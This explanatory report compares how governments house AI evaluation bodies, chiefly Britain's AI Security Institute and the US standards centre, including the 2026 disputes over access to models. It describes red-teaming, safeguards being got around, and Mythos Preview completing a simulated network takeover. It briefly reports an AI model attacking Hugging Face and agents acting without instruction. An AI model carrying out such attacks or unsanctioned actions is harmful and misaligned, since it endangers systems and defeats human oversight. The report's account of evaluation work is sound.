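# How Countries House AI Evaluation Bodies: Ministries, Standards Institutes, Research Organisations and Partner Networks

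## What AI evaluation bodies do and where governments put them

An AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, what harm they could help cause and how well their safeguards work. It mostly tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots and the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that before such bodies existed, companies simply briefed officials on the risks of their newest models. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, the participating companies agreed to independent testing. Britain and the United States founded their institutes that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Many governments have since used the name "AI Safety Institute", or AISI, for bodies that differ a good deal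 in who employs the staff, who pays for the work and who can close them down.

Much of that depends on the host body, which is the ministry, agency, institute or university in which an evaluation body sits. The daily work varies less from country to country.

### From access to publication

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and the case illustrates an evaluation body's work from start to finish.

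An evaluation starts with access, which the developer controls. Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber-attack skills, weapons-related science, harmful manipulation and the risk that people lose control of the system. Anthropic does not name the groups in its account of this testing, but the AI Security Institute has described its own work on the model as pre-deployment testing, meaning tests before release. How much a tester learns depends on which version of the model it receives. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute asked developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further and talk to the company's own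 testers. It wanted this access because a model that refuses to explain an attack may still be capable of carrying one out, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

The institute cannot compel any of this. *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (TNW, September 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable US organisations did receive it. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

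The institute's staff then prepare the tests. They map the steps from an ability to a harm, such as from coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure, and build or choose tests for the abilities those steps require. For cyber-attacks they had long used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tasks test skills in isolation, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together, so the staff built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. They estimate that a human would need 20 hours to do it. In other areas they use automatically graded questions, expert "red-teaming" (specialists probe the model by hand) and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with those who have only older tools such as internet search. They write the methods and a draft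 report before the model arrives, because little time remains for quality checks once a release date is close.

Then they run the tests. In 2024 the institute described a pilot system of three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-tuned prompts, new attack methods, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
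| Elevated | Full red-teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one tier triggers testing at the next. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, a level no model could manage before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The simulations also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore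 limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems to which the attacker already has network access.

The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before a model's release, so that the company can still fix its safeguards. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it also shares them with national security partners and counterparts abroad. The institute uses named lists to restrict who may see what internally, and gives each company and test exercise a code name.

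The last decision is what to publish. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with the detail depending on the reader. The public gets a test's purpose, method, model settings and limits. Trusted bodies such as other governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need to know about every vulnerability. Evaluators hold back questions about weapons and working methods for defeating safeguards. They also hold back a large share of their test questions, because a developer could otherwise train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident. Outsiders therefore can never fully check the most serious findings and have to rely partly on their opinion of the evaluator.

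### Where evaluation stops

An evaluation produces findings that a developer or regulator can act on. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, and said it did so because of what its own tests had shown about the model's cyber skills. A regulator can order a company to act. The EU AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, while Britain's AI Security Institute, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj note, has no regulatory powers. The institute has not claimed to certify systems as safe either, and in 2024 it judged the science too young for an outside test to do so.

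A standard sets out how everyone should test or build AI systems, whereas an evaluation applies a test to one system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium that prepares "zero drafts" of AI standards and hands them to a process led by the private sector. Research funders pay others to do research, and many evaluation bodies do some of this too. In February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a programme to which the institute belongs awarded its first grants to 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the aims their makers intend. A body that does more grant-making or in-house science than testing for government decisions is better described as a research-led institute.

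### The housing choices

Governments have used six main arrangements.

| Housing | How it works | Closest national case |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry directorate | Civil servants do the testing and answer to a minister | United Kingdom |
| Standards institute | A measurement agency adds AI to its existing work | United States |
| Technology agency | A public agency that carries out technology policy employs the staff | Japan |
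| Research organisation or university | An existing laboratory or centre takes on the task | South Korea, Singapore |
| Network without its own legal identity | Existing bodies keep their staff and budgets and work under a shared name | France |
| Hub-and-spoke structure | A small central office sets priorities, and partner institutions do most of the technical work | India |

The host matters first because it gives an evaluation body legal status. A body without it must rely on a partner to sign confidentiality agreements with developers, employ testers and answer in court if a secret leaks. The host's pay rules also apply, which is a problem for a ministry that wants to hire people whom AI companies also want. Security clearance is easier for a government department than for a university. State evaluators can use secret information about threats, and the AI Security Institute runs all its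 evaluations under existing government security procedures. Computing matters more than it used to, as each Mythos Preview attempt on the simulated networks could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The host also affects the body's reputation. A standards institute is known for neutral measurement, while a ministry is close to decisions but raises the suspicion that a minister has a say in the results.

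In practice, evaluation bodies mix these arrangements. Canada's is a government office that funds much of its research through partners, and Japan's sits inside an agency but answers to several ministries. Sources describe Singapore's differently. Mohanty and Bharadwaj placed it in the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University, while *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, listed a government media and communications authority as its parent.

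### How the first comparisons sorted them

The early comparative accounts all date from 2024, when most of these bodies had published little or nothing. In June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj distinguished the bodies by host and by legal powers. In October, *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a report by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest that grouped the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave". These three were governmental, technical and focused on safety. They worked on research, standards and international cooperation, and had very little regulatory authority. The classification describes what the three had in common, so it is less useful for distinguishing a ministry from a standards institute.

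In about September 2024, the Centre for Future Generations classified the bodies differently, as either new or repurposed institutions. It counted the British, US and Japanese bodies as new and those of the EU and Singapore as repurposed, and observed that the new ones, especially Britain's, seemed to move faster. Its own evidence for this is mixed. Singapore had adapted an existing centre and had already red-teamed a leading model, while the US and Japanese bodies were new but slower than Britain's. The US institute was also only partly new, since it was inside NIST from the start.

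Its day counts also need care. The centre counted 81 days to Britain's first progress report and 74 to the US institute's hiring of a prominent head of AI safety, while the EU AI Office had gone more than 104 days without filling comparable posts. These figures measure hiring and announcements, not testing. They also depend on the start date. The centre counted from the naming of senior leaders, and found that counting from funding and announcement instead put the EU office a further 40 days behind the US and 80 behind Britain.

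### Speed, credibility and continuity

Speed should therefore be measured in two ways. The first is the time from a body's announcement to its first published test of a model. Britain's institute opened in November 2023 and published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, which took about six and a half months, or roughly thirteen counting from the start of the government taskforce that preceded it. The second is the time from a new model's announcement to a published result, which was less than a month for Mythos Preview.

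An evaluation body is credible if outsiders have reason to believe its findings. Outsiders can see some signs of this, including whether the staff have the skills, who can stop or alter a publication (a minister, the host's management, the developer), and whether the body discloses its dealings with the company it tests. Under the Canadian guidance, bodies should disclose those dealings and state uncertainty honestly. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval (the range in which its score on similar questions plausibly lies) of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. For the Mythos Preview result of 3 successes in 10 attempts, the same kind of calculation gives a range of about 11% to 60%. The result is therefore good evidence that the model *can* take over such a network, but weak evidence of how often it would.

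A body has continuity if it keeps its staff, money, mandate and leadership when governments or policies change. The easiest sign of continuity to check is how long the body's funding lasts. According to the Centre for Future Generations, in 2024 Britain had committed to maintain its institute's yearly funding until 2030 and Canada had budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, while the US institute had 10 million US dollars for one year and depended on Congress for the next year's funding. Another sign is codification, which means that a statute establishes the body and sets its tasks, so a new minister cannot abolish it alone. A change of name means little unless the body's tasks or people also change.

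A government that wants all three faces trade-offs among them. Quick tests are shallow. The British institute described its light tier as having low accuracy, but a developer's launch date may leave no time for more. Evaluators also need good relations with companies to get access to their models, and Iyer reports a worry that this could lead to "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding risks losing access to the company's next model. It is unknown whether anything like this lay behind the Mythos 5.1 decision. TNW called the British institute one of the most direct critics of how leading agents behave, but OpenAI's agents had drawn criticism too and OpenAI still provided its model.

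Continuity also has drawbacks. The fixed hiring and spending rules that help make an established host hard to abolish also slow down a young team. A body can keep its staff and budget through a change of government by adopting the new government's priorities, but outsiders then have reason to ask whether it chose its tests on scientific grounds.

### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it did not sign the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy, which signed it, are not members, and neither is India.

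Australia takes part in the network through the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on the industry department's website, acknowledges the institute's contribution. The network's published membership lists include Kenya but don't name a host body for it.

The network's members have run tests together. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations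 driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, including private ones, and covers everything from choosing a question to looking for bugs in the results. Much of the advice is practical. For example, evaluators should divide their test questions into separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final scoring. Tuning on the questions used for the score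 will overstate what the model can do.

The guidance covers existing automated tests. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of agents, building new tests and interpreting results. It therefore does not cover Britain's simulated networks, which the AI Security Institute built itself and uses to test agents. Members sensibly agreed first on the least resource-intensive and most repeatable part of the work. The institute names agents as a priority for the next documents.

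Agreeing on evaluation methods does not settle whose interests the network serves or who gets to test which models. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the US centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. If the Financial Times report is right, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, at a time when Britain was coordinating the network.

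## United Kingdom: a directorate inside a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for research funding and technology policy. It is the closest to ministers of the national bodies in this comparison, and among the fastest and best funded.

### From taskforce to directorate

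The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, soon became its chair. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which therefore opened with staff, money and a chair. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus away from bias and free speech and towards risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons. It has worked under three prime ministers: Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026.

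None of these steps required an act of Parliament, because a directorate is an internal division of a ministry. It has no legal personality, so the department acts for it in law. Ministers decide its purpose, and the department funds it from its own budget. The director's job is an ordinary government post, which the Civil Service's *Director AISI* advertised. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in March 2026 how the institute learns about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, the question went to the department and a minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered it.

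The same flexibility lets a government dismantle public bodies quickly. Building Digital UK, which oversees broadband projects, used to be an executive agency. An executive agency is also legally part of its department, but it has its own chief executive and publishes its own accounts. According to DSIT (2026), the government announced on 13 October 2025 that the agency would move inside the department, and it did so 19 days later, on 1 November. The UK Space Agency followed in April 2026. A minister who wanted to merge or split the AI Security Institute would face no greater legal obstacle.

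### Hiring under civil service rules

A ministry that recruits AI researchers faces obstacles besides pay. The civil service must by law appoint on merit after a fair and open competition, and nationality rules apply to many of its posts.

The institute first recruited through Civil Service Jobs, the government's standard recruitment site. A Defence Science and Technology Laboratory notice that still uses the institute's original name directs applicants there for posts as research engineers, research scientists and chief information security officer. In 2024 the institute took its recruitment difficulties to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the merit rule and can grant exceptions to it. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute wanted some of the most sought-after people in their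 fields, who had firm expectations about how employers recruit them. The commission presents the case as an example of how it helps departments hire specialists quickly.

The AI Security Institute can now hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. They have two to four interviews, but they need not answer in the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect. Some posts require security vetting.

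The AI Security Institute has also made an exception on pay. It advertised one research post outside the government's pay framework for digital and data specialists because the work called for deep expertise in advanced AI. The advertisement still listed every selection criterion, as the commission's rules require. At least in that case, the institute had freedom over the salary but had to run a competition on published criteria.

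The institute still pays less than industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, acknowledge the gap but credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government anyway. A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the staff at roughly 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The head of its red team, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, had chosen the institute over a job in San Francisco. Civil service nationality rules might well have kept him out of a non-technical post.

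### The budget

The most often quoted figures for the institute's funding come from the press, not from audited accounts. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, gives an annual budget of about £66 million and an award of £240 million in 2025. These are compatible if the award covers several years, since it would last about three and a half years at that rate. An Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, gives some support to the annual figure by putting the US counterpart's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly £60 million. The New York Times article mentions £360 million of government backing, which must be a total over several years.

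In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so the effect on the institute's annual budget is not yet known.

These sums are large for an evaluation body but tiny for DSIT, which asked Parliament for about £16.1 billion in day-to-day and capital spending for 2026–27. £66 million is about 0.4% of that. A department that large can protect a small team if its ministers want to. It could also cut the team's budget without much public notice, although the institute has become prominent enough to make that harder.

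### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a ministry directorate can work quickly. According to the New York Times article in The Indian Express, the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and reported that the model completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Much of the work behind those six days happened earlier. The staff already had the simulated network and the older models' scores, and the six days exclude any time they had with the new model before the announcement. A body that had no tests ready and first received the model on the day of the announcement could not have worked as quickly, whichever institution housed it.

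The ministry's own contribution is harder to judge. It did not delay the result, which answers one common worry about government bodies. But the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that received the model, so no other government body outside the United States could have published a result for comparison. One fast report might also have been luck, though the wider record is more reassuring on that point, since DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

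### Inspect, the institute's testing software

Inspect is the institute's software for building and running evaluations, and anyone may download and adapt it. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks, usually with the correct answers. The "solver" determines how the model works on each task, which may involve a single prompt, several attempts, or tools such as a command line. The "scorer" then marks the outcome. An evaluator can change the model and keep everything else the same, which makes the results comparable. When a test involves running code, Inspect can confine the code to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so that an attack on a practice target does not reach a real one.

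Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Its open licence helps the institute's credibility a little, because outsiders can examine the software used to pose and mark the institute's questions even when the questions themselves are secret. The licence would also let other evaluators keep using Inspect if a minister closed the institute, though someone would have to take over paying for its maintenance, which the British government currently funds.

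### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, as the Financial Times had reported. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter, which gives Anthropic's position at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access. De Zoete presented the loss as limited. He wrote that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

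A possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners saw the models.

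A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The American official also claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps US agencies had finished with those models first, so the policy already existed but had not previously caused a wait. Or the White House may have just begun to enforce the policy, and the official described it as settled practice.

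Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico article, quotes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 as saying that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Anthropic was therefore discussing with Washington who could have the model, but this does not establish that Washington told the company to leave out the British. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says without qualification that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which is plausible but goes further than anyone has said on the record.

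On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan, by then the AI minister. In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said his government had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, and that the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon.

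His word *retains* implies that the government had not lost access. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named was Gemini, which is made by Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had resumed its deliveries.

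| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Its director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back | Two unnamed sources (Politico) and one unnamed British official (Bloomberg) |
| The request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 | Press accounts; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House reversed its position | The Telegraph, followed by other outlets |
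| The institute is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister, in a public speech |
| Anthropic and OpenAI have resumed full access | No named official has said so specifically |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, which reflects when newspapers learned of the events. The institute already lacked Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter, some time before 24 September, so the interruption to Anthropic's models must have lasted longer than 17 days. The interruption to OpenAI's models may have been shorter, or may not have happened, since the coverage names no model that OpenAI withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the reports identify only Mythos 5.1.

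Without the companies' help, the institute could still do useful work by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a comparison of cyber skills, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would see new cyber abilities several months late. That delay may be tolerable for research, but it defeats the purpose of testing models before release.

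When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Close to ministers or independent by statute

The first argument for keeping the institute inside government is influence. In late November 2026 its two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques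 would be adequate for much more capable systems. On 30 November Burnham put the warning before a committee of MPs. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

Few research organisations get a response like that, but the letter was not its only cause. The week before, a cyber-attack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack. Tom Ough, one of the commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to alarm the prime minister.

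Being close to government also helps the institute with secret work. It recruits from the intelligence agencies and prepares for emerging threats with them, but outsiders cannot judge how much this improves its tests. The diplomatic benefit is easier to observe. When the institute's access was in doubt, a minister from its department lobbied Washington on its behalf.

The first argument for independence is that DSIT promotes the AI industry as well as testing its products. In November 2025 it set up a Sovereign AI Unit, backed by up to £500 million, to invest in British AI companies. The government has also accepted up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. Those credits do not go to the institute, but a gift of that size gives ministers a reason to dislike harsh findings about the two companies' models.

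Ministers also have some control over what the public hears. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) recounts that Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter. A prime minister who disliked such a letter could have chosen not to ask. The department also writes the press releases. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described "huge strides" in safeguards and said in the same sentence that testers could still get around the protections of every system they had tried. Both statements were true, but an independent body could have chosen its own emphasis. No minister is publicly known to have suppressed or altered one of the institute's findings, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because a successful suppression would not become public.

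A statute could fix the institute's tasks, give it a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, and let it publish without permission. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that planned legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but two years later it remains a directorate.

Independence would not have helped the institute much in the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, so a British body with its own statute would have been excluded too, and would have had no minister in its own chain of command to take up its case. A statute would do more to protect the institute from a future British government that lost interest in it or found its results embarrassing. The institute has not yet faced such a government. Its survival under three prime ministers is good evidence that the arrangement can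 last while ministers value the work, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if they stopped.

### Proposals to widen its role

After the dispute, people asked what the institute is for if developers can cut off its main source of work. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Narayan had already told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem the right way to secure tests before release, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. A law making such tests compulsory could bind companies that want to sell a model in Britain, but it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

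Ministers have meanwhile instructed the institute to do more. Burnham wants it to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. But according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, a separate National Agentic Security Unit, with £40 million, will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The new unit will presumably compete with the institute for some specialists.

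Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on privileged access, and propose that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the private firms that check AI systems for customers. Inspect could become the industry's standard tool, and the institute could help define what a firm must be able to do before it may assess AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testing laboratories and certifiers, could then certify the firms that qualify. They accept that this goes beyond the institute's present remit and would need a deliberate political decision. It would also change the institute's position in the market, because a government evaluator would be helping to write the entry requirements for private ones.

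Their second proposal concerns research on problems that no single company has much reason to solve. One is how to verify whether developers or countries are keeping to an agreement about AI. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. The institute would set the research agenda with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. Washington's reported request weakens this argument somewhat, because a broker needs access to both sides' AI systems.

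They also warn against stretching the technical staff too thin, and advise the institute not to become a research funder. It has already become one to some extent through its part in the alignment grants.

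## United States: a centre inside the national standards institute

The American evaluation body is further from ministers than Britain's, at least formally. It is a centre within NIST, the national standards institute, which is an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Congress has never passed a law to establish it.

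### Why a measurement agency

NIST keeps official time, calibrates instruments and sells materials of known composition that laboratories use to check their results. It also writes technical guidance, including a January 2023 framework for managing AI risks. Companies can ignore the guidance, because NIST cannot license products or fine anyone.

Because NIST already had a statute, a payroll and a budget, the Commerce Department could open the new institute within it without waiting for Congress. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved a bill to put such a centre into law (*H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024), but the bill was never enacted.

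NIST also had an existing relationship with industry. The consortium it set up in 2023 to work on AI guidelines and measurement has more than 280 member organisations, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University all endorsed the 2024 bill. Some of this goodwill may be due more to NIST's lack of power than to its expertise, since a company risks little by dealing with a body that cannot punish it. But the goodwill has had practical results. In May 2026 the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, the kind of access the British institute asked for in 2024.

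The centre's technical reputation is hard to measure, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. NIST is not a security agency, so the centre gets security expertise from elsewhere in government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The centre's agreements with developers also allow for tests in classified settings.

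The drawback of opening the institute without Congress is that the executive branch can also rename it, redirect it or close it without Congress.

### The new name and mission of 2025

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that officials described the change as a shift towards innovation and standards. Lutnick also made the centre the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The centre renegotiated its existing agreements with developers to fit his instructions.

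The work itself changed less. The centre continued to test American models and also studied foreign ones. In autumn 2025 it published an assessment of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and their implications for national security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has become the centre's main advocate in Congress, said in January 2026 that the old institute and the new centre shared many functions.

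At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, emphasised standards instead, saying he wanted the centre to "focus on what NIST is really good at". The next month the centre began an initiative on standards for AI agents with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. The initiative promotes industry-led standards and supports research on how to secure and identify agents, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

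Kratsios sounded different by July, when he told the House Science Committee that the government needed to recruit talented people to test and evaluate models, and that this would take resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The hearing came the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. So the 2025 change of mission was a real statement of priorities, but it held up poorly once models began causing incidents.

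### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, but names no source for this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) corroborates the removal, reporting that a director was hired and fired within days that month.

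Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, replaced him. On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section describing these agreements from its website later that month without explanation. No other outlet seems to have reported the removal, which would not in itself cancel the agreements. Two unnamed people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

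In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press confirms that the reports stopped and adds that in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has given no public reason.

During the halt, the public can still read the centre's general advice, but not what it found when it tested a particular company's model. On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes them as voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test agents. Test results matter more for credibility than general advice. The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety,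 where government researchers crash cars and publish the results.

The centre also played little part in the largest government decisions about AI models that summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Fall received a technical briefing, and his staff seem to have tested the model only days earlier, but their findings apparently had little effect. The centre also had little say when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

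Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an Axios report in which an unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant.

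The second name change came in the autumn. It fits Executive Order 14434, in which President Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites guidance to the Marine Corps under which the new term covers the same technologies as the old one and existing rules remain unchanged. Nobody has reported an accompanying change in the centre's tasks.

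### The White House reporting line

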